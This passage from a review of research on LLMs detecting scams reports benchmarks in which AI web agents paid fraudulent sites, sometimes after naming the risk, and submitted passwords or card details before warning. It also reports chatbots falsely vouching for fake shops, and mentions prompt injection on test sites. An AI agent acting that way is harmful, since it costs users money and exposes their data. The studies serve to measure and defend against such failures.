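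They also made sure that at least one clear sign of fraud appeared on screen before that step. The original pages of about half the sites already contained such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the others based on how that type of fraud works. Many fake shops on the open web show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive, so agents might do worse there.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the same models to look around each site and say whether it was legitimate or a scam. The first two columns of figures below come from the errands, and the last two come from this direct question.

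| Model | Went through with the fraud | Stopped and warned the user | Scam sites recognised when asked | Legitimate sites called scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% |

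These models are recent, though most are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. GPT-5.6 Luna's low deception rate does not mean that it noticed more fraud, because it warned the user about as often as Claude Haiku 5.5 did. Another 10% of its attempts ended with neither a payment nor a warning, mostly because the agent got stuck.

Agents went through with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment and 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The sites that fooled the most agents looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. About half of the sites fooled none of the six agents, and 13 fooled all six.

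### Recognising a scam and acting on it

Overall, the models failed to recognise about 3% of the scam sites when asked, but went through with the fraud in 22% of the errands. They recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them, so a labelling test on these sites would have revealed almost none of the problem.

The direct question makes the task easier by raising the possibility of a scam. The task may also have been easier here than on the open web, because some features, such as invented reviews and security seals, appeared only on the scam sites. The models mentioned these fake features on nearly every scam site but named the method of fraud on only a third to a half, so they could often tell that a site was untrustworthy without working out how it would take the money.

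Inattention explains many of the failures. For three of the models, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. The share of errands that ended in fraud fell from about 25% to less than 2%. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the share by only one percentage point, so the agents probably weren't paying just because they were treating the money as imaginary.

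In 220 of the 492 cases where an agent was deceived (45%), it had first named a specific risk on the site, so inattention does not explain every failure. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count towards the rent, and then sent the money. Deceived agents that had raised a concern usually said they went ahead because the user had asked for the task. Agents that stopped often pointed out that the same request did not cover the site's terms. The two groups disagreed about what the user had authorised, and a benchmark with only the labels "scam" and "genuine" does not test that judgement.

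Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found the same gap with personal data. They sent agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to 91 scam sites with an invented user's details, including a social security number, a payment card and a password. When the agents had no guidance about privacy, critical details reached the scammer in 73% of sessions, from 54.5% for Claude to 93.1% for Gemini.

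Under the most demanding prompt, agents had to pause and consider whether the site was safe before submitting anything. They still sent critical details in 35.9% of the sessions in which they flagged the site as suspicious. Not all of these agents knowingly gave the data away, because an agent can flag a site after submitting the data. The paper's title comes from a message that Llama 4 Scout wrote after submitting the social security number and card details.

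*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes another warning that came too late. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to open a document that a colleague had shared. The agent followed a link to a fake Microsoft login page, submitted the real password, and only then explained that the address was a lookalike, although it could have read the address before clicking. Across 30 workplace scenarios, the eight models tested had safety scores from 35% to 92%, and Opus scored highest. 1Password sells a password manager, so it benefits from concern about this problem, but it has published the scenarios and results for others to check.

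The 73% that Roy and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with the 2% in *ScamWorld* for passwords, card details and wallet access. *ScamWorld* used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may be less likely to give away data than the older Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash used in the other study. The sites also differed, and some of those that Roy and colleagues built contained instructions addressed to the agent, a technique called prompt injection. Agents can leak data without it, however. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve recent models and reports leaks on plain sites with no injected instructions or hidden text. No study has run the same models on both sets of sites, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

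Roy and colleagues report that the agents leaked nothing on ten legitimate sites that asked for similar information, and they take this as evidence that agents do not fill in every form. But they define a leak as data reaching an attacker, which cannot happen on a legitimate site, so the definition alone may explain the result. *ScamWorld* has the clearer control, because its agents completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites.

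An annotator that labels a scam "genuine" has misjudged it, but someone may correct the label before it does harm. An agent can pay a scammer without judging the site at all, or after judging it correctly, and the payment may be impossible to reverse. Kanaan and colleagues' models correctly rated notices untrustworthy, then acted on them anyway. Agents also sometimes avoid a fraud only because they could not find the checkout.

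The high rates at which agents are deceived are therefore weak evidence that LLMs label scams badly. They are more relevant to annotation when the guideline asks about something other than deception. For example, an LLM asked to sort product reviews by sentiment may not mention that some of them look fake.

### Misleading page designs

Legitimate businesses also mislead visitors, with page designs known as dark patterns. For example, a shop might automatically add a warranty to the basket. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a page had one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

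The agents that were better at their tasks were also the most vulnerable. This may be partly because an agent that never reaches the checkout cannot buy the warranty. If so, making agents more capable could at first increase the number that fall for such designs.

Capability does not always have that effect. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a November test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did.

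### Chatbots that recommend shops

*ScamWorld* starts with the agent already on the fraudulent site. People can reach such a site by asking a chatbot where to shop, and the company Podqi tested this route. In September 2026, it asked three services the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), an article in Russian. Podqi asked for online shops, other sellers and the brands' regional sites.

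*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. About 9% of all answers showed a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended the site, which is roughly one in 20 of all answers, while 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site.

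Podqi's "risky" category included shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address is harmless until a fraudster takes it over, and a shop selling counterfeits may still send the buyer something. The published percentages combine these categories, so they overstate how often the chatbots pointed to a working scam.

Podqi protects brands from counterfeits, so it has a commercial reason to present the problem as serious. It also chose the questions, and a different mix would have changed the totals, because questions about international delivery and regional sites produced risky addresses in 16% of answers. The share of risky answers also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so each figure describes only the time of testing. The ranking of the three services is probably more reliable than the percentages,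 because all three got the same questions. Google and OpenAI told reporters that they were still improving their protections, while Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests.

The errors had more than one cause. Sometimes a chatbot invented a regional site for a brand that had none. In another case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. This is close to a labelling error because the chatbot made a false claim about a particular site. Where a chatbot listed an address without comment, it may never have assessed the site. Asking the same chatbots whether each address was safe would show how many they could have recognised as unsafe.

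Fraudsters can also exploit a chatbot's outdated information. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that scammers set up copies of Russell & Bromley's website after the company stopped being an independent retailer, and that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to such fakes.

### Measuring a detector in use

The Podqi test was possible because outsiders could ask the chatbots questions and inspect the answers. Evaluating a detector that scans private messages for scams is harder. The company running it can measure precision by checking the flagged messages, but to measure recall it also has to find the missed scams among all the unflagged ones.

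If one message in 1,000 is a scam and the detector catches 90% of scams, only about one unflagged message in 10,000 is a missed scam. Reviewers would have to read around a million unflagged messages to find 100 of them. User reports take less work to collect, but they leave out scams that the victim never recognised. Counts of blocked or checked messages don't solve this problem. For example, the number of messages that people check with ChatGPT doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

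Outside researchers can avoid the difficulty by finding scams independently and then checking whether the detector flags them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that did this with Google Safe Browsing, which browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites. It flagged fewer than one in five phishing websites, and took 4.5 days on average to do so. Safe Browsing is not an LLM annotator, so those figures do not apply to one. But such a delay would matter for any detector, because a site can collect card numbers for three days and disappear before it is correctly labeled.

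## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to reduce labelling errors with extra training, outside information, better prompts and human review. Each remedy addresses only some causes of error. For example, training on rewritten scams may help a model recognise disguised wording, but it cannot reveal whether a courier really sent a particular message.

### Voting and fine-tuning

In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried to fix a weakness the same group had found a year earlier, that three models had lower recall on scams rewritten by GPT-4. They fine-tuned the least accurate of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 messages, split evenly between ordinary scams, rewritten scams and genuine messages. They had collected 5,000 of these and generated the rest by automatically swapping in synonyms, deleting words and reordering sentences. To save computing power, they used LoRA,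 which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here about 0.1% of the total.

Running an LLM on every message is slow, so the researchers run four simpler classifiers first. Three use decision trees. The fourth, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), finds the training messages most similar to the new one and assigns their most common label. The system accepts the classifiers' label if all four agree and otherwise uses the label from the LLM, Llama.

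The table shows the results on rewritten scams and genuine messages.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 59% | 51% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, few-shot | 78% | 85% | 77% |
| KNN alone | 86% | not given | not given |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned Llama with voting | 90% | 95% | 85% |

Fine-tuning turned a poor annotator into a fairly good one. Voting then mostly reduced false positives. If half the test messages were genuine, the false-positive rate fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. Voting also cut the average time per message on a laptop from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds, because Llama no longer processed every message.

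The lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably smaller than reported. The figures for the two few-shot models match those from the group's earlier experiment, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 83% in the earlier one. If 83% is right, fine-tuning alone beat it by four percentage points instead of nine. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also very old by late 2025, and the researchers tested no newer model.

A more serious problem is that the test rewrites closely resembled the training rewrites. The researchers made both sets from similar public collections, using much the same instructions. They call the sets distinct but do not describe checking for shared messages, and both papers give a short note asking someone to confirm a meeting as an example of genuine recruitment mail. KNN's result also suggests similarity, because a method that copies labels from the nearest training messages can reach 86% only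 if the test messages have close neighbours with the right labels.

The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to recognise one style of rewriting, but not how it would do on scams rewritten by another LLM or a human scammer, or revised by someone who had seen Scam Shield's verdicts. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that retraining spam filters on altered messages worked but had to be done often.

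Chang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on two other collections, where it was 88% and 82% accurate, but these contain ordinary spam. About 87% of the messages in the first, the SMS Spam Collection, are genuine, so labelling every message in the full collection as genuine would have been almost as accurate.

Recall also varied by type of scam. The full system caught at least 97% of finance, pet and loan scams but only 77% of lottery scams and 73% of romance scams. The voting step may be a particular risk for scams without obvious warning signs, because a message that all four simple classifiers label genuine never reaches Llama.

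### Supplying missing facts

A fine-tuned model's knowledge stops at the time of training. Retrieval can keep it up to date by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant material to the prompt. When a new scam appears, someone adds an example to the collection without retraining the model.

*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) tested retrieval with ChatGPT-4. The model first extracts features of the message, such as its tone, the organisations named and the action requested. The system uses these features to search for similar confirmed scams and relevant company policies, and the model then judges the message again using the results. In the experiment, the system searched a collection of scam messages that ChatGPT-4 had tagged with warning signs.

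| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Scams missed | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Genuine messages flagged | 17.2% | 3.5% |

Both error rates fell, so retrieval did more than change how readily the model answered "scam". In an inbox where 1% of messages are scams, the drop in false alarms would raise precision from about 5% to 21%. Surprisingly, a collection of scams mainly helped the model recognise genuine messages. Perhaps the model stopped treating every urgent message as a scam once it could compare the message with confirmed scams.

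The test was weak, however. The scams were synthetic, and Chan and Chan do not give the number of messages. Published samples from the retrieval collection contain the placeholder "[FAKE LINK]" where a real scam would have a web address. If the test scams contained it too, the model could have recognised them from the placeholder alone. Chan and Chan also acknowledge that they still need to test the system on new kinds of scam, and handling those is the main reason for using retrieval.

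Examples of past scams provide public knowledge about how scammers write, but they cannot establish who sent a particular message, such as the one to Dana about tennis.

When a message contains a link, an annotator can also investigate the linked site. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *ScamFerret*, built an agent that starts from a web address and chooses among nine tools. It can read the site's pages, search the web and social media, and look up the domain's registrant, registration date and security certificates. After each result, the model records the findings and either picks another tool or gives a verdict. It can make at most ten tool calls per site.

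The researchers tested it in April 2024 on 1,200 scam sites and 1,200 legitimate ones. These included shops in English, German and Japanese, and English-language technical support, cryptocurrency and investment sites. They compared it with a single prompt containing the web address, the text of the top page and a list of common scam features. The table gives the results for the four English categories.

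| Model | Accuracy, single prompt | Accuracy, ScamFerret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.1% | 88.7% |

With GPT-4, recall rose from 79.0% to 96.4% and the false-positive rate fell from 12.5% to 2.0%. Outside facts probably do not explain the whole improvement, because GPT-3.5 gained almost as much while mostly reading only the sites' own pages. Reading more than the top page may have helped a good deal by itself.

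The outside facts may also have been too easy to find. Nakano and colleagues took the scam sites from public lists of reported scams, and many of the legitimate ones from a web directory and the review site Trustpilot. GPT-4 often searched for a site's name with the word "review", and it cited user reviews in 64% of its explanations. It could therefore have found the same reports the researchers used to label the sites, and they do not describe blocking those sources. A new scam site would have no such reports.

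When the GPT-4 agent found no complaints about a site, it sometimes wrongly concluded that the site was legitimate. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had probably made a similar mistake when Topcuoglu and colleagues added link-check results to the prompts. The agent's false alarms had other causes. Fifteen of the 18 legitimate sites it flagged contained phrases such as "free shipping" or promised unusually large returns. It also sometimes distrusted a site because the owner had hidden their registration details, which many honest owners do.

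A scammer could also post fake reviews. The researchers argue that manipulating several sources at once would take too much effort to be practical, but they did not test this. A domain's age is harder to fake than its reviews, though a scammer can buy or hijack an old domain.

Each check with GPT-4 took 73 seconds and cost about 21 cents, so checking 100,000 links a day would have cost about $20,700 a day. Prices have fallen since, but a platform would still save money by running the agent only on links that a cheaper classifier could not label confidently.

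### Prompts refined on real complaints

Some labelling errors come from an unclear definition, and a better prompt may fix those. *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon, 2024) uses complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where people can choose the category "fraud or scam". This category combines scams, which the paper defines as tricking the victim into acting, for example by sending money, with other fraud, in which someone takes the money without the victim's consent.

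The researchers labelled 300 complaints by hand, 64% of them as scams. They tested prompts on this set and revised them after reading the errors. In the final version, they ask Gemini 1.5 Flash one question and GPT-4 two, and label a complaint a scam only if all three answers indicate a scam.

Requiring annotators to agree lowers both false positives and recall. Suppose three annotators each have 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. All three would flag 0.95³, or about 86%, of the scams and only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the other complaints. Real errors overlap, so the false-positive rate would fall less than this.

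On the 300 complaints, the ensemble had a precision of 95% and a recall of 84%. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had revised the prompts to fix errors on the same complaints. They then ran the ensemble on 2,569 complaints from 2024. It labelled 1,333 as scams, and 97% of the labels in a random sample of 133 of these were correct, so its precision remained high on new complaints. The researchers did not sample the 1,236 complaints the ensemble rejected, so its recall on new complaints is unknown.

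The ensemble did much worse on complaints that consumers had not filed under "fraud or scam", with a precision of 25% and a recall of 33%. Scams are presumably rarer among these complaints, which may explain the low precision, but the low recall means the prompts worked less well on them.

Some errors came from irrelevant details. One customer reported that strangers had taken money from a company account, which is fraud but not a scam under the definition. Under one prompt, both models called it a potential scam, and GPT-4 cited the bank's poor customer service as evidence. Chadalavada and colleagues observed that the models tended to rely on such details when complaints were unclear, instead of declining to decide. GPT-4 also described Lexington Law, a credit-repair company that the same agency had fined, as reputable.

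A customer who complains wants the reader to understand what happened, and often says outright that it was a scam, so a complaint is not a deceptive input. The experiment is good evidence that careful prompts can help a model apply a difficult distinction to honest accounts, but it provides little evidence of how well the same method would work on the messages that deceived those customers.

### Letting the model propose and people check

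Another approach is to divide the work between models and people. *PsyScam* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this to label the psychological techniques in 1,126 scam reports, such as creating false urgency, impersonating an authority or promising riches. An LLM read each report and proposed techniques, quoting a passage as evidence for each. Two people then independently checked the proposals, and a third settled any disagreement.

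Reviewers can check a quoted passage faster than they can search a whole report for nine techniques, and they can remove techniques that the model wrongly proposed. But reviewers who mainly check proposals will seldom find techniques that the model missed. Ma and colleagues considered this a minor problem because, in their experience, the model "rarely misses" relevant techniques.

Their own results cast doubt on this. When they gave GPT-4.1 mini the same prompt and compared its answers with the final labels, its precision was 83% but its recall was only 72%. The model that made the original proposals may have been better, but the description of the procedure does not name it. But the 72% could be too high. If the original model and the reviewers both missed a technique, it would be absent from the final labels, and GPT-4.1 mini's measured recall would not fall if it missed the technique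 too.

The same limit applies to scam detection. Suppose 1,000 messages include 100 scams, and a model flags 120 messages, 72 of them scams. If people check the 120 and remove all 48 false alarms, precision rises from 60% to 100%, but recall stays at 72%. To find the other 28 scams, or at least estimate how many there are, people must also read some of the messages that the model labelled genuine. Ideally, they should not see the model's label, since it may influence their own.

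### Sending uncertain cases to people

A platform can also let the annotator answer "uncertain" and send those messages to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each referral. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a scam, *M* the cost of missing a scam, *F* the cost of blocking a genuine message and *r* the cost of a referral. Answering "genuine" has an expected cost of *pM*, and answering "scam" has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. If the reviewer is always right, referral is the cheapest choice when

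*r*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*F*.

Suppose a missed scam costs £40, a blocked genuine message £10 and a referral £1. The platform should refer every message whose probability of being a scam is between 2.5% and 90%. If a referral costs £4, the range shrinks to 10–60%. If it costs more than £8, no message is worth referring.

Real reviewers make mistakes, so the expected cost of those mistakes has to be added to *r*. This cost can be large when the reviewer has no more information than the model. In the earlier example of the parcel email, fraudsters sent 70% of the copies, so labelling it "scam" has an expected cost of 0.3 × £10, or £3. A reviewer who sees only the text can do no better than answer "scam" as well, so the referral just adds £1 to the cost. Referral helps only if the reviewer can find out something new, for instance by asking the courier or the recipient.

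The number of referrals also matters. Suppose an annotator reads 100,000 messages, 1% of them scams, and refers 5,000 to human reviewers as uncertain, including 300 scams. At a minute each, the reviews take about 83 hours. If the reviewers did as well as the briefly trained participants in the NEST-Phish study, they would find about 224 of the 300 scams, or one for every 22 minutes of work. They would also wrongly flag about 526 of the 4,700 genuine messages. More experienced reviewers with access to sender records should do better, but they cost more.

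Referral also requires the model to identify the messages it is likely to get wrong, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In tests by Topcuoglu and colleagues, o1 rarely answered "Uncertain" where the experts had, while Mistral 7B, under one of the prompts, gave that answer for most messages. The models that Casanova and colleagues tested stayed confident even when given the wrong definition.

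Disagreement between classifiers is another possible signal, and Scam Shield uses it to decide when to consult Llama. This signal fails when all the classifiers make the same mistake, as they might with a friendly opening message. A platform could deal with some of those cases by waiting. If an annotator cannot classify "Hi Dana", it can look again after the next few messages, before the sender has asked for money.

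### Testing whether an LLM can replace annotators

Before replacing human annotators with an LLM, a researcher may want evidence that its labels are good enough. Accuracy alone does not show this when the human annotators disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a statistical test that compares the LLM with each annotator in turn. At least three people and the LLM label the same 50 to 100 texts. The test then has five steps.

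1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana. For each text, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the LLM, and the share who chose the same label as Ana.
2. Give the LLM a point if its share is at least as large as Ana's, and give Ana a point if hers is at least as large as the LLM's. A tie earns both a point.
3. Average the points over all the texts. Call the LLM's average ρ<sub>f</sub> and Ana's ρ<sub>h</sub>.
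4. Test whether ρ<sub>f</sub> is significantly greater than ρ<sub>h</sub> − ε, where ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. If it is, the LLM "wins" against Ana.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance ε lets an LLM pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The researchers recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. It is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money.

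Suppose that, out of 100 texts, Ana agrees better with the other annotators on 15, the LLM on 7, and they tie on 78. Ties count for both, so ρ<sub>h</sub> is 0.93 and ρ<sub>f</sub> is 0.85. The standard error of the difference is about 0.046. With ε at 0.2, the test statistic is (0.08 − 0.2) / 0.046, or about −2.6, and the LLM wins. With ε at 0.1, the statistic is about −0.4, which isn't low enough for the LLM to win.

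Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Almost all the models passed on some tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Without worked examples in the prompt, none passed when comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for datasets in which different people labelled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the LLM passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. The paper tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Even with each model's best prompt, only 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the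 Persuasion dataset. Human agreement on that dataset, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.31. Replacing one of the three human labels with Gemini's label from the default prompt lowered it to 0.06.

Omar and colleagues also tested the new version on a set of small pictures with known answers, and it did well. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people label those pictures correctly 94% of the time, so agreement with people is a good guide to the truth there.

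Human annotators' labels may not be a reliable standard for deceptive text. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, an LLM gets the best possible score by always copying the annotators' majority vote. Suppose 100 messages include the openings of 20 wrong-number scams. Three experts label all 20 "genuine", and everyone labels the other 80 correctly. An LLM that got all 100 right would disagree with the experts on 20, so ρ<sub>f</sub> would be 0.8 and ρ<sub>h</sub> would be 1. The difference is exactly 0.2, so the LLM could not win against any expert, even with the largest recommended allowance. An LLM that repeated the experts' 20 mistakes would pass. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human annotators.

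The test can also fail to detect a useless annotator when scams are rare. If 1% of messages are scams, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. An annotator that labelled everything "genuine" would agree with careful people on about 99 of the 100 and pass easily. Something similar happened with the summaries, 89% of which people had given the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B also gave the top score most of the time and passed on consistency, although its ratings across all four aspects of the summaries had the weakest correlation with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving rare labels more weight.

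Neither study included scam messages. Passing the test on restaurant reviews shows only that a model can replace people at labelling those reviews. To learn whether it can replace them for scams, a researcher would need to run the test on scam messages, using reference labels based on who sent each message.

### Auditing an annotator on scams

An audit can measure an LLM annotator's recall and false positives directly. In an invented example, a platform draws 1,000 random messages from those it receives. Investigators trace the senders where they can, without seeing the annotator's labels, and find 30 scams and 970 genuine messages.

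The annotator caught 27 of the 30 scams, so its measured recall is 90%. With so few scams, the true figure could be quite different. If *p̂* is the measured rate and *n* the number of cases, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. For 27 out of 30, the interval runs from 74% to 97%. The annotator might therefore miss one scam in 30 or one in four. Even if it had caught all 30, the interval would extend down to 89%.

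The false-positive rate is more certain because there were many more genuine messages. The annotator flagged 19 of those 970 (2.0%, with an interval from 1.3% to 3.0%).

The random sample is too small to give a useful estimate of recall on particular types of scam. If three of the 30 were reply-based and the annotator caught two, the interval for its recall on them would run from 21% to 94%. The platform therefore needs separate samples of the cases most likely to cause errors. It might collect 200 click-based scams from schemes that appeared after the model's training ended, and 200 reply-based scams. It should test the reply-based scams twice, first with only the opening message and then with the conversation up to the last message before the request for money. Another 200 genuine messages about payments, deliveries and accounts would show whether the annotator flags ordinary business.

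| Sample | Cases | Flagged as scams | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams in the random sample | 30 | 27 | 90% recall | 74–97% |
| Recent click-based scams | 200 | 168 | 84% recall | 78–88% |
| Reply-based scams, before the request | 200 | 150 | 75% recall | 69–80% |
| Reply-based scams, opening only | 200 | 40 | 20% recall | 15–26% |
| Genuine messages in the random sample | 970 | 19 | 2.0% false positives | 1.3–3.0% |
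| Genuine messages about payments and deliveries | 200 | 24 | 12% false positives | 8–17% |

The platform should report these rows separately, because recall pooled across all the scams would depend mainly on how many of each type the auditors had chosen to collect. It should calculate precision from the random sample alone, because only that sample has the platform's real base rate. In that sample, 27 of the 46 flagged messages were scams, a precision of 59%.

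Recall on opening messages may be only 20% because many of those texts are impossible to classify on their own. To test this, the platform could give experienced reviewers the same 200 openings mixed with genuine wrong-number texts. If the reviewers did no better than the model, the remedy would be to wait for more of the conversation, and further work on the prompt would probably be wasted.

The intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong reference labels or for scams that the auditors could not collect because nobody reported them. To narrow the interval for an overall recall of about 90% to five points either way, the auditors would need around 140 scams. Finding that many would require tracing about 4,600 random messages at a base rate of 3%, or about 14,000 at 1%. The auditors would also have to repeat the audit with new messages as scammers adapt.
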